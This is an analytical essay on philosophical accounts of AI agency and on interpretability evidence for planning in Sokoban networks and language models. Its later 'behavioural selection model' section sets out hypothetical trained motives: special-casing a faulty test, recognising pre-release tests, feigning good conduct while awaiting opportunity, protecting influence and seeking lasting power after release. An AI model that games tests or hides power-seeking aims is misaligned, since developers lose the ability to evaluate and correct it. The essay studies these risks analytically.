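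Butlin later softened this verdict in *The agency in language agents*. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he now asks whether a system can produce outputs explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. By this test, a chatbot without further training is a borderline case, because it might learn systematically from the text in its prompt. Chatbots fine-tuned by reinforcement learning qualify, with some reservations, and so do language-model agents that keep memories, reflect on them and consult a list of goals.

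According to the slides, Butlin also distinguishes these goals from desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has an urge to turn on radios but sees no value in doing so. Butlin thinks a state is a desire only if it plays a part in practical reasoning and the agent acquires and revises its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. For instance, frustration can lead a person to give up one of two conflicting aims. A language-model agent whose designer has fixed its list of goals doesn't meet this condition. One question in the slides is whether Butlin has independent grounds for the condition or chose it to get the verdict he wanted. The Radioman example supports the claim that a desire must be more than an urge, but it less clearly supports a requirement about how desires arise.

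### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that search forward through a model of their environment have a form of agency that may reasonably be called action for reasons. According to Dung's summary in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, such a system represents what each action leads to and how good the result would be. These facts count in favour of an action, given the system's goals, and the system acts on them.

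Suppose the discounted optimiser with γ = 0.9 has learned that charging fills its battery and that a full battery allows three steps of work. It chooses to charge on the basis of these facts. The Q-learner charges because charging has a value of 6.31 in its table, but it stores no information about why charging has that value.

Dung objects that this shows only that the system calculates the best action from separate information about outcomes and their value. The brain might do the same when it controls a muscle, using representations that the person cannot experience or reflect on, and few philosophers would count that as the person acting for a reason. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can examine its reasons and endorse or reject them, but he leaves open whether something simpler would be enough. To meet this standard, the robot would have to be able to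 consider whether a full battery is a good reason to charge, as well as use that information in a calculation.

### The perfect duplicate

Suppose a perfect replica of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp. Philosophers call this replica a swampman. It would walk and talk like the original, but it would not have learned to do either. Butlin thinks it would not be an agent at first. It could become one as its own learning began to explain its behaviour.

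Anyone who thinks a system's goals depend only on its present organisation will find this hard to accept. If a memory fault happened to turn a blank robot into an exact duplicate of the discounted optimiser, the duplicate would charge at the same times, swap its commands after the same rewiring and refuse the same offers to stop. An operator would need the same precautions with both robots.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that AI systems can have beliefs and desires, and sets no condition on their history. For List, a belief represents how the world is, while a desire either sets a target or ranks the states that could come about. On this definition, a robot that represents its charge and ranks the results of its actions has both, however it came to do so. List treats Dennett's intentional stance as evidence that a system is really an agent, rather than as the definition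 of an agent. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog* and argue that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject arguments from low-level computational details, such as the claim that a model is "just" some simple kind of program.

Writers who judge a system by its present organisation disagree about which features matter. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model the results of its possible actions. A planner has this ability even if an engineer supplied its model, but an ordinary Q-learner seems to lack it because it has no model. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that accounts based on internal representations should also require mechanisms that keep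 a system from undermining its own aims. The robot with a safety reflex does undermine its own aims, since it declines the offer to stop only when its future is worth least.

If we look only at how a system works now, we still have to explain what its representations represent. AlexNet and a frozen Q-learner both calculate numbers and pick the highest. For the Q-learner to rank actions by their results, its value of 6.31 must stand for future reward rather than how well the word "charge" fits the battery reading. Butlin can say that it stands for future reward because later rewards produced it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys theories that don't need this appeal to history, on which a state's content depends on the information it carries, what causes it, or how its structure mirrors the world. The paper also covers theories on which selection determines content.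 On these theories, a toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving objects because such states helped its ancestors catch flies.

List's definition refers to representations, so if their content depends on selection, whether a system meets the definition still depends on its history. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this need not exclude language models, because training preserves weights that reduce error, much as natural selection preserves traits that improve fitness. Butlin could agree that such training gives the weights a function but deny that it gives the model a goal.

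### Dung's graded account

Dung doesn't look for a single line between agents and other systems. He describes a system's agency by its position on five scales:

- Goal-directedness: whether it seeks or maintains certain states in many different circumstances.
- Autonomy: whether it starts its own behaviour, and how much it relies on learning instead of built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy: whether it can affect the world without someone else's help.
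- Planning: how far ahead it can act for the sake of later results.
- Intentionality: whether it acts for reasons.

A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, because its other abilities would serve no purpose. For example, a robot that moved entirely at random would start its own behaviour and affect its surroundings without aiming at anything. A system above this minimum can score high on some scales and low on others. A person who is paralysed except for the eyes may score highly on everything except efficacy. Dung therefore says that one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as highly on every scale and higher on at least one.

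Dung follows Dennett in counting a system as minimally goal-directed if describing it by its goals helps to predict, understand or control it. A chess engine qualifies, and so does a sufficiently complex next-word predictor, whose goal Dung takes to be predicting text accurately. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. A highly goal-directed system must calculate an action's value from the action's outcomes, as the discounted optimiser does when it searches through a model. A Q-learner is less goal-directed because it stores values for actions.

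Dung wants an account of agency to be neutral about origins, so that evolved, designed and other systems can all qualify. But he follows Butlin in counting behaviour as planning only if the system has learned how one thing leads to another. He explains that planning needs some flexibility, which requires the ability to learn these relations. Being able to learn is a different requirement from having learned. A frozen Q-learner has learned but can't learn any more, while the accidental duplicate of a learning robot can learn but hasn't yet. If flexibility is what matters, the ability to learn is the better test, and Dung can keep his account neutral about origins.

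### The four types on each view

The table applies Butlin's 2022 account and List's definition to versions of the robot.

| Robot | Butlin's account, based on history | List's definition, based on present organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light rule written by an engineer | No goal | No goal, because it represents no target or ranking |
| The same rule, learned from reward and then frozen | Goal | No goal, for the same reason |
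| Episodic optimiser with a supplied model | No goal | Goal |
| Discounted optimiser that learned its model | Goal | Goal |
| Frozen Q-learner | Goal | Unclear, because it ranks actions but stores no outcomes |
| Supervised copy of the Q-learner's values | No goal | Same answer as for the Q-learner |
| Drive-based planner with a supplied model | No goal | Goal, to keep its charge near the set point |
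| Drive-based planner that learned its model | Goal | Goal, to keep its charge near the set point |

Butlin's account divides the robots within each type by how they acquired their behaviour. List's definition follows the typology more closely, because it depends on what a robot stores and compares when it acts. A drive-based robot can also have a goal without having a desire. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), Butlin distinguishes desires from basic drives such as the drive for food.

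Butlin suggests testing his account on living things. It would gain support if it counted most animals as agents but excluded most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms, because it would then match how people already use the word "agent". However, someone who thinks only a system's present organisation matters could accept the same list for different reasons.

A system's history is useful evidence when nobody can read its mechanism directly. For example, if a network learned from delayed rewards, that is a reason to expect it to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. But if an observer had complete descriptions of two systems and found them identical, learning that they had different origins would not change any prediction about what they would do next.

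History can also suggest the wrong goal. On Butlin's account, the goal of Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent was presumably to get its reward for touching the coin, even though it generally ignored the coin once the researchers had moved it. Butlin could say that the agent failed at its own goal, just as a heart can fail at its function. By that standard the agent did badly, but an observer could have better predicted where it would run by assuming that its goal was to go right.

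## Which structure trained networks and language-model agents have

Knowing how engineers trained a network reveals little about how it chooses, because reward depends only on behaviour. After each attempt, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by a high total become more likely, however the network arrived at them. The robot earns the maximum of 9 points over 12 steps whether it stores the 36 entries from backward induction, repeats the calculation at every step, or obeys its red light except on the last step, so the reward does not favour any of these methods. Training may still favour one because small adjustments reach it more easily or because it fits in a smaller network. Researchers cannot identify the method from the reward alone, so they have to look inside the network or test it in different circumstances.

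### Planning inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million steps. Its designers had used a model-free method, so they gave it no way to predict the effects of its moves. Bush and colleagues would count the network as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and let them influence its moves.

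The researchers began with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the 8 by 8 board, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's own movements. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before playing, its routes became more accurate.

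A probe can read information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether altering this information changed the network's route. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long path for pushing a box. The network normally took the short path. They then added activity from trained probes that marked the short path as one the network would never take and pointed towards the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the network took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of the first set of levels and 56 to 81 percent of the second. With untrained probes, it did so in 28 to 34 percent and 4 to 32 percent.

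In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a similar network builds its routes. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game that nobody had supplied. An obstacle produces a negative signal that travels back along a route and erases its last few steps, so an alternative can take over. Of the network's 96 channels (separate grids of internal activity), 59 held routes. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6 percent drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still caused a 41.3 percent drop, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers found the same features in four other networks.

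This network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend its routes. This change could not have made a list of memorised positions work on a larger board.

The Sokoban network therefore resembles an optimiser that plans within one episode more than it resembles a Q-learner, although its training method suggests the opposite. The resemblance is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not identify what 21 of the network's channels do. Routes compete by the strength of their activity, and that strength is not obviously an estimate of future reward. The network's design makes its plans unusually easy to find, because its internal grids line up with the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open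 whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

### The layers of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is harder to classify because its parts have different origins. Developers first train a network on a large amount of text to predict the next word fragment. The network gives every fragment a probability, a program picks one, and the network runs again with that fragment added to its input. Under the typology, this pretrained predictor is a learned stimulus-response rule because its probabilities, like an image classifier's scores, measure how well each option fits the input, not what would result from choosing it. Butlin's doubts about whether such predictors are agents apply to this part of the agent.

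Developers then train the same network by reinforcement learning, with rewards for whole answers or completed tasks, such as code that passes its tests. This changes only the network's weights, making early words more likely if they tend to lead to a good result. The network could end up with a better set of rules, an internal search like the Sokoban network's, or some of each.

The outermost layer of a language-model agent is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. According to Shkolnikov, this loop supplies the objective, access to tools, checks on the work, retries and stopping rules. A schedule may decide when a run starts, and a separate verifier may test the result so that the model doesn't certify its own work. Much of the loop consists of condition-action rules, such as "if the tests fail, try again, and stop after five failures". But a loop that collects several drafts,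 scores each one and submits the best is an optimiser, even if the model that wrote the drafts is not. A loop can also regulate an internal quantity, such as the length of the agent's history, which it shortens whenever the history nearly fills the space the model can read. Some loops rewrite their own code, though Shkolnikov notes that an external score still determines which changes they keep.

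Memory can give an agent a longer horizon than its model has. Training may have rewarded the model for each task separately, but if the agent's loop saves notes and loads them the next day, the agent can pursue one project for months. It reads what the project is at the start of every run, so the project ends if an engineer deletes the notes.

Suppose a language model controls the robot. Its developers pretrain it on logs from the red-light robot, then reward it for total points over 12 steps, and finally run it in a loop with a safety rule. The table shows what the robot does when it has 1 unit of charge and one step left.

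| What is in control | What determines the choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained predictor | Which action usually comes next in the logs | CHARGE |
| The same network after successful reinforcement learning | Whatever training strengthened because it earned points | WORK |
| That network in a loop that overrides it when charge is low | The loop's rule | CHARGE |

The first and last robots charge for unrelated reasons. Removing the override would change what the last robot does without changing its model's weights.

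### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A network that outputs one fragment at a time may still represent what it will write later. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it had active patterns for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". It then compared the character's hunger to a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model called the hunger a powerful habit instead, so the ending had influenced the words before it. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found patterns for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, possibly because their tools missed some.

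Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence came from a few examples in a single model that outsiders cannot inspect. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhymed with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity while it completed a new couplet. Most models then rhymed with the first sound about as often as they normally rhymed at all, and the words before the rhyme changed too.

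Maar and colleagues also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The earlier words in the second line must therefore have made that rhyme more likely. The researchers conclude that all these models plan implicitly.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more cautious conclusion about models in the Qwen-3 family. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the preceding text so that the word fits. In an easy case, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it is going to write "accountant". Among the models whose internal features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters,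 did this reliably. The smallest always wrote "a". In models with at least 4 billion parameters, strengthening the features for the planned word often corrected a wrong article.

The evidence was weaker for couplets, which required planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen made the largest model switch to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time by altering features at the end of the first line, compared with its normal rate of about 60 percent for correct rhymes. But the earlier words in the rewritten line did not lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and still steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme no more often after the rewritten line than after the original one.

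*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain why the results differ. In larger models from three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect, even though the original activity contained information about the rhyme. The rhyme depended instead on the model's activity at the last word of the first line, which the model could still use when it produced the rhyme.

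Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever of these positions had the greater effect. A change at the last word could alter the rhyme even if the model had chosen no ending in advance, so successful steering is weak evidence of planning. Their test with the missing word is stronger evidence because it measures whether the line itself leads to the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" still sees the correct "an" when it predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. During reinforcement learning, the model continues its own text, and a poor beginning can spoil the result. They therefore expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning, but they did not test this. If they are right, results from small models trained mostly to predict text may understate how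 much the models behind current agents plan.

A model that chooses a rhyme in advance is planning over about one line of text. A next-word predictor can therefore use a word it has not yet written to select the words before it, which a simple stimulus-response account would miss. This does not show that the model has a goal that lasts beyond the poem.

### Holding a quantity near its set point

A drive-based controller has to stop when it has enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could do the same. At each step, the model read the level of a quantity and its target, and replied with the number of units to add. The level also changed at random by between −5 and +3. Each unit added earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.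 Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt, and could see its full history of actions and rewards.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to regulate. With two independent quantities, they often regulated both for tens of steps and then let one grow unchecked. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, 25 and 30. By step 99 it was adding 325 units to a quantity that was already more than 10,000 above its target. On that step it earned 325 points for the units and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

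The models also had trouble dividing effort. In another task, they could divide 10 units between two totals at each step. Each total had diminishing returns, and imbalance was penalised. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but gave all 10 units to the first total from step 11 to the end. Telling the models to keep the totals balanced improved their performance but did not eliminate such failures.

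Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe this behaviour as resembling a runaway optimiser, but make no claim about its mechanism. The scores are evidence against reading that description literally, because a system maximising its points would not have accepted a loss of 110,000 to gain 325. One explanation they consider is that the models were copying their own earlier replies, and "15, 20, 25, 30" is an easy pattern to continue. If so, the models were continuing text, as they had learned to do in pretraining, instead of doing the task. But in another run the additions rose and fell irregularly while the quantity climbed more than 200 units above its target, so if the model was copying there, it was copying something looser than a sequence of numbers.

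Even a perfect performance would not have shown that the models have drives, because the set points were in the instructions and the quantities did not measure the models' own condition. The failures are also limited evidence about current agents, since both models were small and far more capable ones now exist. An engineer could correct the fault without retraining either model by adding a loop that rejects any addition to a quantity above its target. The agent as a whole would then stop adding to that quantity, even if its model kept trying to.

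### How far ahead an agent looks

Developers commonly give a language model a single reward at the end of each training episode, so early and late actions receive equal credit. This resembles the episodic optimiser's score more than the discounted optimiser's, but the trained model's goals could cover a shorter or longer period than the episode.

Time preference is harder to measure in a language model than in the robot. If a researcher asks the model to choose between sums of money at different dates, and its answers show the preference reversals of hyperbolic discounting, it might be reproducing a human pattern, because it was trained on text by and about people who show such reversals. Its answers also might not match its behaviour on tasks. A model might choose a larger, later payment but skip ten minutes of preparation that would save an hour later in a programming task.

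A more direct test would be to give an agent the option of a step that sets it back at first and brings a benefit only after 5, 50 or 500 further steps, and find the delay at which it stops taking that step. The loop that runs the agent could still distort the result. If the loop ends every run after 40 steps, even a patient agent has good reason to ignore a benefit that arrives at step 50. The researcher would have to vary the step limit as well as the delay, and tell the agent about both.

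### The behavioural selection model

The behavioural selection model, which AI safety researchers set out in December 2025, is a framework for working out which motives would produce the behaviour that reward selects. It treats a trained system as a collection of motives, each of which favours actions that the system predicts will lead to a particular result. A motive gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it and developers to keep it.

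The framework places possible aims along a chain of causes. A coding agent's actions determine whether its code passes tests. The test results determine its reward, and the reward determines which motives have influence when the developers release the model. Those motives can then affect the world for years. Three families of motive, each aimed at a different part of this chain, could earn the most reward.

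In one family of motives, the system aims to be selected by training, or aims for something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. In a second, it has a long-term aim, such as having as many paperclips as possible in fifty years, and it seeks reward because it can do more to achieve that aim if its motives survive training. In the third, it has a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing whatever tests are present and pleasing whoever reads the answer, which together happen to earn a high reward.

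Suppose a coding task has ten tests worth 1 point each, one of which is faulty and fails correct code. A model that wants to write correct code, as its developers intended, scores 9. A capable model from any of the three families adds a special case for the faulty test and scores 10. Training therefore favours all three families equally over the intended motive.

They can differ in other situations. For example, developers might make a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed test environment, when the model has information that accepting may prevent its release.

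| Motive | Faulty test | Offer of reward for harm | After release, if nobody can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Special case | Accepts | Probably acts as though reward were still possible |
| Being released and having influence | Special case | Refuses | Protects its influence |
| A long-term aim | Special case | Refuses | Seeks lasting power to serve the aim |
| A mixture of narrow motives | Special case | Depends on which motives the offer triggers | Depends on the situation |
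| The developers' intention | Correct code | Refuses | Does what the developers intended |

Accepting the offer is good evidence of a problem, but refusing is ambiguous, because both a well-intentioned model and one waiting for a better opportunity would refuse.

In this typology, a model that seeks reward in the current episode is an episodic optimiser. A model with a long-term aim is an optimiser with a far horizon, and it may discount the future slightly or not at all. A model with a mixed structure could mostly follow stimulus-response rules but optimise in particular circumstances.

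Other considerations affect which family training is likely to produce, and they don't all favour the same one. A single aim such as reward can guide behaviour in situations that training never covered, whereas a collection of narrow motives may have gaps. Many possible long-term aims would give a model reason to earn reward, so one of them might arise simply because there are so many. But a model with a long-term aim has to work out that earning reward serves that aim, and training may favour motives that don't need this extra reasoning. Pretraining matters too, because it influences what a model tries. If a model never tries a trick that would earn more reward, training can't strengthen it.

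Developers also select among models by testing them before release. This can remove harmful motives if the tests detect them. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may instead end up with one that recognises the tests.

### Objections to the selection model

An observer can fit any behaviour into the third family, drives, by adding a separate motive for each action in each situation. The framework's proponents accept this and consider it useful, since it lets them describe rules and goals in the same terms. But a utility function can also be made to fit any behaviour, by awarding 1 point for following the existing policy. The framework can be used to predict behaviour only if the observer limits the number of motives beforehand.

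Other critics think the framework omits the most important influence on very capable systems, which is their own reasoning about what they want. A person may give up an ambition after thinking about it, and a system that can examine its aims might do the same. One of the framework's proponents later agreed that reflection could be the main cause of AI motives. The framework is also harder to apply to agents that keep learning or share memories after release, because selection never stops. The proposed answer is to choose a time and ask what gave each motive its influence by then. This keeps the framework consistent, but predictions would require detailed knowledge of what the agents had read and remembered.

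The order of events in training might also matter more than the final reward. A model that is penalised early on for a crude trick may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded, and its motives would depend on that early penalty. The framework's proponents concede that it will predict badly if such accidents are common. Developers also train models on written descriptions and examples of good conduct, which some critics consider more promising than adjusting rewards. The framework can include such training as another form of selection, but its simplest diagrams omit it.

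Critics also object that each of the three families could contain both safe and dangerous motives, so the classification may not give developers the information they most need. Defenders reply that agents in different families differ in how far their ambitions extend, much as Carlsmith argued about models that seek reward only within an episode. Carlsmith's caveat about long episodes also applies to this reply.

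In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. This gives some reason to take the first family seriously, but the experiments measured a tendency, and a model in the third family could have the same tendency alongside many others.

### How firmly these goals can be attributed

A full description of a model's mechanisms would settle many of these questions, but nobody has one for a large language model. Hanna and Ameisen traced causes through their models using auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into recognisable features, but few of these networks are publicly available for large models. Their method also doesn't explain how the model determines which earlier words to attend to. They say that using the method to monitor hidden planning is still a significant technical challenge.

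The evidence for a goal is strongest in the Sokoban network, because researchers can read its plan, change it and watch the player follow the new one. Saying that the network aims to get the boxes onto the targets therefore describes part of its mechanism as well as its play. Similar experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B support a narrower statement, that the model sometimes settles on a rhyme before writing the line.

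It is safest to assume that a working language-model agent has the objective it was given. Saying that a coding agent "is trying to fix this bug" usually predicts what it will do next, even though Everitt and colleagues found that models did not always use their full abilities on a task. The goal belongs to the model and the loop that runs it together. If an engineer replaces the objective in the loop and the agent immediately works on the new one, the old objective was never a lasting goal of the model.

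A claim that the model itself wants reward, influence or survival needs evidence that holds when its instructions, loop and memory change. Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind that the models they tested seek the grader's approval. It justifies treating reward-seeking as a real tendency that developers should measure, but not assuming that every trained model ultimately wants reward. There is less reason to attribute drives to models. An agent whose loop shortens its history when space runs low regulates one of its own quantities, but the set point is written in the loop's code, and changing it would not change how the model works.
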